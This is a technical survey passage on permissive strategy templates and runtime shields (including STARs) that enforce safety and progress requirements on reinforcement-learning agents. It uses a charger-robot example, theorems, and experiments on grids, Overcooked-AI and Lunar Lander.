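Anand, Nayak and Schmuck argue that a most general controller combines less well than a template, even though it leaves nothing out. They describe such controllers as more complicated and needing more computation, and say that the method for combining requirements restricts them so much that it loses many joint solutions that templates keep. The claim about combination rests on analysis alone, because they found no available implementation to test, although Klein's thesis reports one in a verification toolset called Vereofy.

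### Adding requirements and losing moves

To combine templates, the designer applies all their rules together. The robot that has to keep returning to charge and eventually stop visiting B gets the live group {A→C, B→C} and the co-live moves A→B and C→B. A strategy that follows all these rules meets both requirements. Such strategies exist in this case, and one is to go back and forth between C and A.

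A template's rules may clash. A template is conflict-free if every state has a move that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and every state where a live group starts has such a move within that group. The algorithms for single objectives always produce conflict-free templates, and cycling through the remaining moves then always works. But combining conflict-free templates may create conflicts.

When that happens, the algorithm assigns a new highest odd number to the states with a conflict in every objective, so the play may visit them only finitely often. It then recomputes the templates. For k parity objectives with numbers up to 2d + 1, the total time is O(kn^(2d+3)). The exponent depends only on the largest objective, whereas in GenZiel, a complete algorithm for the same problem, it grows with the sum over all objectives.

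The algorithm needs less computation but is incomplete, so it can miss solutions. In an example from Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, the agent can wait forever in state *a*. The first objective allows only finitely many visits to state *b*. The second is a parity objective in which *a* has the number 0, *b* has 2 and all other states have 1. Waiting at *a* meets both objectives, because 0 is then the only number that recurs. But the template for the parity objective puts the moves towards *b* in a live group, because 2 is the highest even number in reach, while the template for the first objective makes the same moves co-live. The algorithm then bans *a* in the long run and wrongly reports that the agent cannot win from any state, when it can win from every state.

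Anand, Nayak and Schmuck used their tool PeSTel to test how often this happens. They took games from a competition for synthesis programs. Some split naturally into several objectives, and the researchers added objectives at random to the others. The times are averages in milliseconds.

| Test | PeSTel | GenZiel | Games where PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 games, all objectives at once | 343 | 64 | 74% |
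| Over 1,400 games, all objectives at once | 60 | 47 | 93% |
| The same games, one objective at a time | 91 | 208 | 97% |

PeSTel's averages are higher in the first two rows because it is slow on a minority of games, typically those that the agent cannot win from any state. GenZiel detects this quickly, while PeSTel first works through most of the objectives separately. When objectives arrive one at a time, PeSTel reuses its earlier templates, while GenZiel starts again from scratch. PeSTel found the full winning region in every game except a couple that ran past the ten-second limit. This is good evidence that the missed solutions are rare in such games, but weaker evidence about requirements that a person would write, since most of the added objectives were random.

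Templates also help when moves become unavailable. The designer marks the lost moves as unsafe and checks for conflicts. Suppose the road from A to the charger closes. The live group {A→C, B→C} then has no usable move at A, so the check reports a conflict, even though the robot can still charge by way of B. The algorithm then solves the game again without the lost move and finds the new live group {B→C}. This overly strict check adds computing time but doesn't rule out any solutions. In tests on more than 200 games, most had no conflict even after a random 30% of the moves had failed, and the conflicts that did occur involved very few states.

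### Templates with a battery gauge

*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) adds quantities such as energy, which the rules so far do not cover. In an energy game, every move adds to or draws on a budget that must never fall below zero. The template gives each move an activation value, the smallest budget with which the agent can make that move and still be certain of never running out. The agent may make any move whose activation value is no more than its current budget.

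The algorithm starts with all values at zero and updates them until nothing changes. For a move with weight w that leads to a state of the agent's, the new value is

max(0, lowest value among the next moves − w).

If the next state belongs to the environment, the calculation uses the highest value instead of the lowest. It takes O(nmW) time, where W is the largest weight.

Suppose leaving the charger, C, adds 9 units to the robot's battery and every other move uses 1. Leaving C then has value 0, going to C has value 1, and moving between A and B has value 2. A robot with 1 unit left must go to C. If it arrives with an empty battery, it can make eight moves between the work sites on its next trip. If it returns early, it keeps the surplus and can stay out longer next time, because an energy game puts no upper limit on the battery.

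The cap of 8 follows from the battery, so no one had to choose it. Anand and colleagues prove that the template includes every winning strategy for an energy objective. This is possible because the objective is a safety requirement for a given starting budget. A designer who can measure consumption can therefore use an energy objective instead of choosing a deadline by hand.

For a long-run average, the template includes every winning strategy with finite memory, but not every one with infinite memory. In the charger game, suppose the robot must average at least 2 per step. The strategy of staying away from the charger for longer and longer achieves this. But each visit to the charger puts its total reward further behind that of a robot that never charges, and this shortfall grows without limit. The template includes only strategies whose shortfall stays bounded, so it excludes every strategy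 that meets both the average and the charging requirement.

Combining quantitative objectives with progress is harder still. Anand and colleagues' mixed templates keep unsafe and co-live moves but drop live groups, which are the valuable part of a template for an agent that has to keep returning to a goal. In the charger game, a mixed template can guarantee charging only if it marks A→B or B→A as unsafe or co-live, because otherwise the robot can shuttle between A and B forever and still satisfy the template. The robot must then eventually stop using one of these moves for good, which limits its long-run average to at most 1, half the optimum.

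Mixed templates suit co-Büchi objectives better, since those objectives need no live groups in turn-based games. Anand and colleagues tested the templates on 245 games that combined an average with a set of states to avoid in the long run. When that set contained 25%, 50% and 75% of the states, the algorithm missed part of the winning region in 10, 30 and 28 games, respectively. When objectives arrived one at a time, the algorithm was up to about 10,000 times faster than a complete algorithm on the hardest games, though it could be slower on easy ones.

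### When the other player is a person

A shield that must win against every possible environment may not exist if the environment is a person with different goals. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance*, Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compute one template for the robot and another for the human. Every play that achieves the robot's task complies with the human's template. If the human follows their template, every strategy that follows the robot's template achieves the task. The robot's template may still exclude some strategies that would work.

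The robot makes up for the missing timing rule by picking at random among the moves its template allows, so it tries something else when it returns to a state where its last choice made no progress. It also counts how often the human makes co-live moves or avoids a live group. When the frequency exceeds a threshold α, the robot asks for a particular move. It always warns about unsafe moves.

Gitelson and colleagues ran the method on a robot arm that took turns with a person to place blocks on a 3 × 3 grid. They also ran it in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen with about 68,000 states, where a program played the human. Computing the templates for the kitchen took about three minutes. When both cooks had the same recipe, the robot adapted without making any requests. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, the two ended up taking turns, and with α = 0.07 each got its own soup about half the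 time. With compatible recipes and frequent requests, up to 95% of runs satisfied both.

The guarantee depends on the human eventually doing what the robot asks, so the method is not strictly a shield. Choosing randomly among allowed moves is also a poor way to earn reward. But the method uses the human's help, which an ordinary template does not use.

### When both sides move at once

*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players choose at the same moment. In one example, a robot has to enter a green cell alone while another robot moves around the same grid. If the first robot's choice is predictable, the other can always block it, so the first robot must choose at random and can then win only almost surely.

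The rules therefore have to apply to probabilities. The probabilities that the agent gives to co-live actions over successive visits to a state must have a finite sum. For a live group, each action the opponent might take determines a set of actions with which the agent would make progress. The probability of the least likely of these sets at each visit, summed over all visits to the group's states, must be infinite.

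The charger game is a special case in which the opponent has no choice. Suppose the robot goes to the charger with probability 1/i on its i-th visit to a work site. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the robot follows the template and charges infinitely often with probability one. If the probability is 1/i² instead, the sum is finite, so the robot eventually stops charging with probability one.

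A robot that uses the probability 1/i charges so rarely in the long run that its average reward tends to the optimum of 2. But after 100 visits to work sites, it has a one-half chance of not charging during the next 100 visits, and its expected waiting time until the next charge is infinite. Even with exact conditions on the probabilities, the template puts no useful limit on how long the robot goes without charging.

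Anand and colleagues cover safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, but not parity. For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, their templates again exclude some winning strategies, and combining templates can again miss solutions. The added randomness lets an agent adapt during a run. When the other robot in the grid example used fixed but unknown probabilities, the first robot estimated them from what it observed and adjusted its own probabilities within the template's limits. It reached the green cell alone much sooner than with a fixed strategy.

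## How does a shield act on a template while the agent runs?

A strategy template identifies the moves that make progress but leaves their timing open. STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields) sets the timing using the agent's own policy and a pressure towards progress that grows the longer the agent delays. Anand and colleagues designed it as a post-shield for stochastic policies, which many modern learning algorithms produce. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every action, the shield adjusts these probabilities, and the agent draws its action from the result. The shield doesn't change the policy itself, so the designer can retrain the policy without changing the shield.

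The agent's action probabilities are useful to the shield because they reflect some of what the agent has learned about reward. A policy that gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.01 in effect ranks them, and a shield that changes the probabilities only slightly preserves most of that ranking.

Before the run, a program computes a winning template from the game graph. The template wins surely if the program treats chance events as an opponent's moves, and almost surely if it treats them as random. Both computations require the possible outcomes, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

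### From proposed to shielded probabilities

Suppose the policy proposes an action with probability p. The shield first blends this number with the template's rules to get a weight:

| The action is | Its weight |
|---|---|
| unsafe | 0 |
| co-live | p − γ × (number of times the agent has made this move so far) |
| in a live group | p + γ × (number of visits to the group's starting states since the agent last made a move from the group) |
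| none of these | p |

The enforcement parameter γ is positive. When it is close to 0, the weights barely change from one visit to the next, and when it is close to 1, they change drastically.

The weights no longer add up to 1, so the shield raises any negative weight to zero and divides every weight by the total. It then sets every probability of θ or less to zero, where θ is a small threshold that the designer also picks, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total.

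The threshold makes a live move certain. Without it, the probability of a live move would approach 1 but never reach it, and the agent would win only almost surely.

A shield can leave the agent with no action to choose. If the policy puts all its probability on an unsafe action, every action ends up with a weight of zero. Anand and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every action's probability before applying the shield, which also makes a deterministic policy stochastic. The threshold θ can also rule out every action. With ten equally likely actions and θ = 0.1, the shield would remove all ten. Keeping θ below one divided by the number of actions avoids this.

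### A trip in the charger game

The template for the charger game is the single live group {A→C, B→C}. Its counter n is the number of moves the robot has made between the work sites since it last charged. Let the trained policy always go from C to A, and let it go from either work site to C with probability 0.02. Set γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.1. After the first normalisation, the probability of going to the charger is

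(0.02 + 0.1n)/(1 + 0.1n),

and the probability of going to the other work site is 0.98/(1 + 0.1n).

After 10 visits to work sites without charging, the probability of going to C is 1.02/2 = 0.51. After 88 visits, the probability of going to the other site is 0.98/9.8 = 0.1, so the threshold removes that move and the robot has to charge. No trip can last longer than 90 steps.

So there is a deadline here, even though the template has none and nobody typed in a number of steps. It follows from γ, θ and the policy. In a longer version of the paper, Anand and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the policy. If every state belongs to at most one live group, as in a template for a single objective, no live group's counter can exceed

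max(1, (1/θ − 1)/γ).

Here the bound is 90, which allows trips of at most 92 steps whatever the robot has learned.

The threshold also blocks charging at first. When the robot first arrives at A, n is 0 and the move to C has a probability of 0.02, so the shield removes that move and the robot must go to B. After that move, the probability is 0.12/1.1, or about 0.11, and the charger becomes available. A smaller γ prolongs the delay. With γ = 0.01, the robot must make nine moves between the sites before it may charge.

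Keeping the same policy and θ = 0.1, one can compute the effect of γ from the formula:

| γ | Longest possible trip | Average trip | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 3.7 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 6.1 | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 882 | 17 | 1.80 |
| 0.001 | 8,802 | about 99 | 1.96 |
| No shield | no limit | 51 | 1.93 |

The average trip is much shorter than the deadline because the robot gets a new, larger chance of charging at every visit. With γ = 0.1, only about one trip in 80 includes more than ten moves between the sites. The chance that a trip lasts the full 90 steps is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

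Gradual pressure is a poor choice for a designer who mainly wants a deadline. With γ = 1, no trip exceeds 11 steps and the robot earns 1.09 per step. A plain cap of 9 has the same deadline, and the same trained policy would earn about 1.70 under it because the cap does nothing until the last moment. Gradual pressure makes more sense if the designer wants the robot to charge often and can tolerate a rare long trip.

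The row for γ = 0.001 is odd because the robot charges about half as often under this shield as it would with no shield, and earns slightly more. The threshold causes this by blocking the charger for the first 89 moves of every trip, even when the policy would have gone there by itself. Setting θ to 0.01 would fix this, because the threshold would no longer block the policy's own 0.02 probability of going to the charger. But with γ = 0.1, the longest possible trip would rise from 90 steps to 972.

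Unlike the counters for live groups, those for co-live moves never go back to zero. Suppose site B is closing, so that A→B is co-live, and let γ be 0.1 again. Each use of the move lowers its weight by 0.1, leaving 0.08 after nine uses. On the robot's first stop at A after charging, however, the move to C has a weight of only 0.02, so the robot still goes to B with probability 0.8. After the tenth use the weight is negative, and the robot never makes the move again. In this example the rule works more like a lifetime quota of about 1/γ uses than a gradual fading. A designer who lowers γ to allow longer trips therefore also allows more visits to the closing site.

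When several objectives put a state into several live groups, the groups' additions compete. Suppose the robot has to keep visiting two goals in opposite directions. Each visit to one goal resets that goal's counter, while the other goal's counter keeps growing until the moves toward that goal dominate. The simple formula for the deadline no longer applies, but the robot still keeps reaching both goals.

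### The guarantees and their conditions

Anand and colleagues prove five theorems about the shielded policy. All assume a winning template, positive γ and θ, and a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

The correctness theorem covers every parity objective. Because the shielded policy follows the template, every run from the winning region meets the objective, surely or almost surely depending on the template. The proof shows that unsafe moves have probability zero, that the agent uses up the quota of each co-live move, and that no live group's counter can grow forever without the threshold removing the alternatives.

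A shield should also interfere with the agent as little as possible, which is hard to define for liveness. A safety shield interferes minimally if it blocks an action only when the action could lead to a violation within a bounded number of steps. A liveness requirement can't be violated within a bounded number of steps, so Anand and colleagues compare the probabilities of histories with and without the shield. For any length l and any ε > 0, there are values of γ and θ such that every history of length l from which the objective is still achievable has a probability under the shield greater than its original probability minus ε.

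γ and θ may have to be very small. Starting from its first arrival at A, the unshielded charger robot makes at least ten moves in a row between the sites with probability 0.82. With a shield at γ = θ = 0.1, that probability falls to 0.025. The theorem's guarantee is also weak for long histories, because a robot that acts at random is unlikely to follow any particular one. Once a history's probability without the shield is below ε, the shield may rule it out altogether.

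Another theorem bounds a penalty for interference, similar to the 2019 quantitative shield's penalty for each override. The penalty at each step is the total variation distance between the proposed and the shielded probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences), multiplied by a weight of at most W that may depend on the history. In the charger game at n = 10, the shield raises the probability of charging from 0.02 to 0.51, so the distance is 0.49. If the template consists only of live groups, suitable values of γ and θ keep the expected long-run average penalty below any chosen ε. The restriction to live groups is necessary because an agent that favors an unsafe or co-live move has to give it up whatever the values of γ and θ.

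The longer version gives an explicit bound on this average,

½W|A|²θ + W|A|γ/(1 − m)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and m is the highest probability with which the policy passes up the live moves at some state. For the charger robot m is 0.98, and 1/(1 − m)² is 2,500. To guarantee an average charge below 0.1 from this bound, with W = 1, the designer would need a γ of around one hundred-thousandth. The true charge is smaller than the bound, but the calculation gives an idea of how far "suitable values" can be from practical ones.

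The theorem on reward requires every state to be in the winning region. For discounted reward, this is the only requirement, and with suitable γ and θ the shielded policy earns within ε of what the policy would earn without the shield. The proof cuts the run off once the remaining reward is negligible, then applies the theorem on histories to the part before the cut. If some states are losing, Anand and colleagues recommend training the agent with an ordinary safety shield that keeps it inside the winning region.

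For average reward, the whole model must also be a good end component. In the longer version, this means that the agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability, and that from every state with an odd number it can force a visit to one with a higher even number. The charger game meets this condition, but the two-state game of Wen and colleagues does not, because an agent that leaves the state worth 10 can never return. No setting of γ can prevent that loss. Models with several good end components are also a problem, because the shield has no access to the rewards. It cannot select the component that gives the highest average reward and may steer the agent into a poor one.

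Both results compare the shielded policy with the trained one, not with the best policy possible. A badly trained agent stays badly trained.

Inside a good end component, a policy that gives every move some probability already makes progress with probability one, without any shield. STARs can make that progress certain and visits to the even-numbered states more frequent. By the last theorem, if the template wins surely, then for every δ up to 1/|Q|, where Q is the set of states, some values of γ and θ make every run visit the even-numbered states in at least a share δ of its steps. In the charger game the limit is one third, which the robot reaches by repeating C→A→B→C. With an almost-sure template, the frequency also depends on the probabilities in the environment, and the guarantee does not hold for every δ.

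The guaranteed frequency of reaching the goal falls considerably with distance. On a larger map, the live group for each layer around the goal has its own counter, and a robot that reaches an inner layer can drift back out before it makes the next inward move. In the worst case, each additional layer therefore multiplies the wait by roughly the bound on the counter. With a bound of 90 and three layers, the robot might need about 90³, or 730,000, steps to reach the goal.

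The theorems on histories, interference and reward hold when γ and θ are small enough, and the theorem on frequency holds when the pressure is large enough. The deadline grows with (1/θ − 1)/γ, so it lengthens without limit as γ and θ shrink. Together, the five theorems don't guarantee near-optimal reward with frequent visits. No shield could guarantee both in the charger game, because each trip loses at least 3 units of reward regardless of its timing.

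### Changing the pressure during a run

An operator can change γ while the agent runs, without solving the game again. Anand and colleagues treat this as the main advantage over earlier methods, and mention raising γ when an alarm requires a robot to reach a safe zone. The longer version of their paper also mentions a robot that must reach its charging station because its energy is critically low.

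Suppose the charger robot has made ten moves between the work sites under γ = 0.1, and the operator raises γ to 1. The probability of going to the other site drops to 0.98/11, or about 0.09. This is below the threshold, so the robot goes to the charger at once.

The timing of the alarm matters because γ multiplies the counter. If the alarm sounds when the robot has just reached its first work site, the counter is zero and γ has no effect. With θ = 0.1, the robot cannot choose to go back at that point. It has to make one move between the sites first, and then it needs a γ of at least 8.8 to be certain of charging. For emergencies, a designer would do better to add a rule that directly forces the move to the charger.

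Lowering γ carelessly can break the guarantee. The correctness theorem assumes a fixed γ. If an operator started at 0.1 and halved γ after every move between the sites, the product γn would stay small and shrink towards zero. The threshold would keep blocking the charger, and the robot would never charge. A positive lower limit on γ is enough to prevent this, because the product then grows as the counter does.

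The adjustment is almost too easy with discounted reward, because the operator can get a high return without giving up progress by keeping γ close to zero at first and raising it later. In the charger game, this amounts to the earlier plan of shuttling for 73 moves and then working for no reward. Anand and colleagues describe this trick and, because of it, report experiments only with policies trained for average reward.

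The template can also change during a run. The software lets a user draw walls and new goals on the map while the robot moves, and it recomputes the template after each change. A template treats permanently failed actions as unsafe moves. If an action fails only occasionally, the shield excludes it while the fault lasts. The guarantee still holds under the new template if the robot is then in a state from which it can satisfy all the requirements together. This condition is usually easy to meet for new goals, since most robots can retrace their steps.

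### Tests on grids, in a kitchen and with a lander

The most informative experiment used 383 random grid worlds with sides of 5 to 13 cells and randomly placed walls. Each had a region with rewards and a goal region that the robot had to visit infinitely often. The distance between the two regions was 0.1 to 0.2 times the length of the grid's side in 194 grids and 0.7 to 0.9 times in the other 189. Anand and colleagues found a policy that maximised average reward and ignored the goal, then ran it with the shield for 100,000 steps in each grid, for values of γ up to 1.

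As γ rose, the robot visited the goal more often and its reward fell further below the maximum. Both effects were stronger in the grids where the goal was far from the rewards. A longer detour adds more steps without reward, so the robot needs a smaller γ to stay equally close to the maximum when the goal is farther away.

They also compared STARs with a naive method that makes the trained policy more random. For a similar reward, the shielded robot visited the goal much more often. The naive method could not raise the frequency above a very low level, whereas STARs could raise it a great deal by giving up reward. A robot that acts more randomly wanders over the whole grid and finds the goal by accident, while the template's live groups lead the shielded robot there directly. Each point in this comparison averages only over the grids where the robot's reward was within a given distance of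 the maximum, so the points do not all cover the same grids.

Random wandering is a weak baseline, however. A robot with a map and a step counter could walk straight to the goal whenever its time ran out, and the charger game suggests that this would be a strong competitor. Anand and colleagues did not test such a deadline shield. They also did not run the 2019 quantitative shield, which they regard as the closest earlier tool, because it was not publicly available. The experiments therefore show that γ controls the trade-off as intended, but not that STARs gets more reward than another liveness shield would at the same frequency.

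The tests in Overcooked-AI, the simulated kitchen, examined how the method handles larger game graphs. The cooks had learned to make one kind of soup, and the requirement was that they also make another kind infinitely often. Anand and colleagues enlarged a cramped kitchen step by step, producing game graphs of 68,000 to 2.2 million states. Computing the shield for the largest graph took about an hour. This computation happens once, before the run, and they expect that grouping similar states would shorten it. The graph still has to list every state, so the method needs a finite model that somebody can write down.

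Lunar Lander, a benchmark in which an agent steers a small spacecraft with its thrusters, has no such model. Anand and colleagues started the lander higher and placed the landing pad at random. They used proximal policy optimization to train a policy for 50,000 steps to touch down safely anywhere. For the shield, they divided the lander's position into a 60 × 60 grid and treated each action as moving it by exactly one cell. The real state has eight dimensions, and the thrusters affect the craft's motion in far more complex ways.

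The comparison used 200 simulated landings with each of three controllers. The safety shield only stopped the lander from leaving the area or coming down outside the pad.

| Controller | Landed on the pad | Average steps to a landing on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| With a safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| With STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The difference in success is large, even though the map used to steer the lander was crude. The safety shield kept the lander away from the wrong places but didn't direct it toward the right one. The live groups directed it there, which also made its landings quicker. The speed comparison is less reliable than the success-rate comparison because the trained policy reached the pad only 21 times on its own.

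The correctness theorem does not guarantee that the lander will reach the pad, because it requires a game graph that includes everything the environment can do, and the lander's grid leaves out most of its physics. The lander missed the pad in 13% of the runs, which the theorem would have ruled out if the grid had been accurate. The task also ends after one landing, so it tests whether the shield can get an agent to a goal once, but not whether it can keep the agent returning to it.

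Anand and colleagues report that the 87% came "with the right choice of 𝛾". In the grid worlds, the right choice depended on how far the rewards were from the goal, which a designer who builds the shield before settling the reward cannot know. With STARs, the designer therefore chooses γ and θ instead of a cap, and their effect on the length of a trip is harder to predict. But an operator who finds that the robot charges too rarely can increase γ during the run and see the effect within a few trips.

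## How does the choice change what the agent learns and earns?

Anand and colleagues add STARs to a policy that has finished training, so their shield affects what the agent earns but not what it learns. If a designer runs a shield during training, the choice of restriction also determines which moves the agent can try and which rewards it observes as it learns.

### Three sources of lost return

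Lost return is the gap between the best reward available without the requirement and the reward that the trained agent earns under its shield. Let J\* be the best reward without the requirement, J_win the highest reward that winning strategies can reach or approach, J_shield the same for strategies the chosen shield allows, and J_learned the reward the agent earns after training. Then

J\* − J_learned = (J\* − J_win) + (J_win − J_shield) + (J_shield − J_learned).

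We call the three brackets the requirement loss, the restriction loss and the learning loss. None of them can be negative while the shield is running. The designer can reduce the requirement loss only by changing the requirement. A different shield can reduce the restriction loss, and better or longer training can reduce the learning loss.

In the charger game with average reward, J\* and J_win are both 2, so the requirement loss is 0. The restriction loss is 1 if the shield forbids the move from B to A, 5/3 if it forbids the move from A to B, and 0.27 if it uses a cap of 9. If the robot has learned nothing better than the round C→A→B→C under this cap, it earns 1 per step instead of 1.73, a learning loss of 0.73.

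The requirement loss is positive if the robot can reach the goal only by leaving the rewarding region for good. Suppose the charger is at the bottom of a ramp that the robot can go down but not up. From C, the robot can only visit a third site, D, and come back, earning 1 on the way out and nothing on the way back. Every winning strategy eventually sends the robot down the ramp, so none averages more than 1/2. The requirement loss is 3/2, and no choice of shield can reduce it. With discounted reward, the requirement loss is 0 again, because the robot can move between A and B any finite number of times before going down. A cap on the number of those moves then causes a restriction loss.

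The final rewards of a shielded and an unshielded agent are not enough to separate these losses. They can be separated in Wen and colleagues' experiment with counters because the best possible return was known to be 10 and the learned returns followed a simple formula for the best play under each counter. Almost all of the shortfall from 10 was restriction loss.

For safety, a designer can avoid the restriction loss altogether. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the shield, or filter, as part of the environment. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the environment responds and gives a reward as if the agent had proposed the safe replacement. The paper proves that if a policy is within ε of the best in this filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a result within ε of the best safe policy.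 The proof requires that the filter override an action only when the action would take the agent out of the largest safe region. In two simulated driving tasks, agents trained with approximate filters of this kind earned at least as much reward as agents trained without one.

A fixed progress shield with finite memory can also be treated as part of the environment, so an agent can learn the best policy the shield allows. But the charger game has no least restrictive shield, and every fixed cap has a restriction loss above zero.

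A tighter shield can still lead to more reward if it makes learning easier. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package in the wind, using safety shields that allowed a collision risk of 0, 3% or 5% over 20 steps. With the 3% and 5% shields, the drone learned faster and earned more than it did without a shield. An unshielded agent can follow any policy that a shielded one can, so it must have earned less because training didn't find the best policy available to it. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to take a long detour around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for shielded agents early in training, in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava.

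Wen and colleagues found that lengthening a progress shield's deadline reduces the restriction loss but requires much more training.

Almost all experiments on training under a shield concern safety. For progress shields, Wen and colleagues measured how much extra training a counter requires, and Anand and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses when a shield is added after training. The evidence that agents miss useful data or come to depend on their shield is from safety shields and similar restrictions, so both effects are still inferences for progress shields.

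### Moves the agent never tries

Suppose the shield forbids the move from A to B. The robot learns that going from B to A earns 1 and that the other allowed moves earn nothing, so it settles on C→B→A→C for an average of 1/3. It never learns that the forbidden move earns 3. If that move earned 0 instead, the designer would have chosen the better of the two one-way rules, but the robot would collect the same data, so no amount of training under this rule can distinguish the two cases.

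An agent misses less under a cap, because even a cap of 1 lets the robot try all six moves. If the agent records the reward for each move, it can calculate that a cap of 9 would earn 1.73 per step. This calculation fails if rewards depend on how long the robot stays away. For example, if the robot earned a bonus for its fifth consecutive move between the work sites, an agent under a cap of 1 would never discover it.

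Safety shields have the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of shielding, and add that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that adapts to the data the agent collects. The agent also has to explore actions outside the current shield to gather enough data, which creates a trade-off between exploration and safety. Exploring outside a progress shield may be less risky, because the agent can make one extra move between the work sites and still reach the charger if the battery lasts.

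Blocking moves can also help an agent find good behaviour. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) compares action masks, which are pre-shields that remove actions from the agent's options, for a drone that has to cover a target area and recharge. The drone learned the task very early with the strictest mask. With the weakest, it crashed in 10–20% of cases throughout training and never solved the task. Without a mask, agents got stuck in one of two poor habits, and some never took off. The comparison used only three training runs per mask, but the differences were large.

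The timing of a shield's interventions also affects the data the agent learns from. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, most of them with safety shields. Some shields switched to a backup controller at the last moment, while others made small corrections earlier to keep the agent away from danger. In simulated spacecraft docking, the corrective shields led to success earlier, but agents with last-moment shields needed less data to reach a high return. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of situations those agents explored. None of the 880 agents had a progress shield, but if the same holds for progress, a cap that does nothing until its limit is reached should be better for training than the gradual pressure of STARs.

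### A counter the agent cannot see

Suppose a post-shield enforces a cap of 1 and the agent observes only the robot's location. At A, the agent proposes going to B. If the robot has just come from C, it goes to B and earns 3. If it came from B, it has already used its one move, so the shield sends it to C and it earns nothing. The value of the proposal therefore depends on how the robot usually reaches A, which changes as the agent learns. The environment seems to the agent to keep changing, even though the shield and the world stay the same.

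Hiding the counter can also reduce the best reward the agent can learn to earn. Under a cap of 4, the robot does best to make three moves between the sites and then go to the charger, which earns an average of 1.40. It visits B twice on this trip and must act differently each time, which an agent that chooses only by location cannot do. Such an agent does best to shuttle until the shield stops it, which earns an average of 1.33.

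The remedy is to let the agent observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, as Alshiekh and colleagues assume. The shield and environment then form a single ordinary decision process, and any algorithm that converges on such processes also converges under the shield. If the shield picks replacement actions itself, its rule for picking them must not change over time. Könighofer and colleagues similarly require the shield's restrictions to stay fixed for convergence. An agent trained under STARs would therefore need to observe all the shield's counters, and an operator who changed γ during training would lose the guarantee of convergence.

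With some shields, the agent needs no extra information because it can work out the shield's state from what it already observes. This is true of many simple safety shields and of both one-way rules in the charger game.

The counter slows learning. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for every move in every state needs 6 estimates without a counter and 4m + 4 with a cap of m. With a cap of 9, it needs 40 estimates and has to learn what it gains by going from A to B nine separate times. A neural network that takes the counter as an extra input might need less data because it can generalise between neighbouring values, but Wen and colleagues did not test one in their counter experiment.

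### Leaving the charging to the shield

An agent can earn the highest reward possible under a post-shield with a cap of 9 without proposing to charge. At each work site it proposes going to the other one, and after nine moves the shield sends it to C. If the designer then removes the shield, the agent shuttles between the work sites forever and progress stops. Its average reward rises from 1.73 to 2, so anyone who watches only the reward will think that removing the shield was an improvement. A test for dependence on the shield therefore has to count visits to the goal.

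Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to learn from a proposal that the shield overrides. The agent can assign a penalty to the action it proposed, or it can give that action the reward that the shield's replacement earned. With the second option, proposing a forbidden action is as good as proposing the replacement, so an optimal policy may still propose forbidden actions. A penalty discourages such proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. With either option, the shield therefore has to stay on after training.

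Their experiments also show that penalties can make learning worse. In one grid world, a robot had to visit two regions in a set order while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Some agents proposed a ranking of three actions, which allowed several updates per step. Only the agent that proposed rankings and received no penalties found the optimal path. The test closest to charging was the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield enforced this deadline without changing the agent's performance.

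In the charger game, a penalty works well if the agent can see the counter. The agent can then avoid even a small penalty by proposing C itself after the ninth move, and it earns the same reward. An agent that sees only its location cannot tell when to do this. If it chooses its moves without randomness, it keeps relying on the shield until the penalty exceeds 8 per override, then switches to C→A→B→C, which earns an average reward of 1. Even an agent that sees the counter may stop charging if the designer removes the counter along with the shield.

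Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a simulated drone to measure how much a learning agent depends on a safety filter. The drone had to fly a figure of eight, and the filter corrected commands that would break limits on its position, speed or angle. During training, the agent received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

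| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A weight of 10 prevented the drop in average return and lowered return by only 3.4 points compared with the best filtered result. When the agents flew without the filter, though, their returns varied much more between runs, and all of them still broke the limits.

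Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its performance drops significantly without the shield. In two-dimensional docking, one group of agents trained without penalties succeeded in 92% of trials with the shield and 34% without it. With a small penalty for each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with and without the shield. Even within one setting, the random seed affected whether an agent became dependent, so a single successful run without the shield is weak evidence that a training method avoids dependence.

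Pre-shields can also make an agent dependent on them, because an agent that can never choose a blocked action has no reason to learn when to avoid it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) examined the effect of removing a mask after training. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The masks mainly removed actions that could not work at that moment, such as going downstairs where there were no stairs. The best masked agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it.

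They largely solved the problem by also training the network to predict which actions the mask would allow. When the agent used these predictions instead of the mask, it scored 43.2. For a progress shield, the network would need the counter as an input, or a memory of its own, to predict when the shield will send the robot home.

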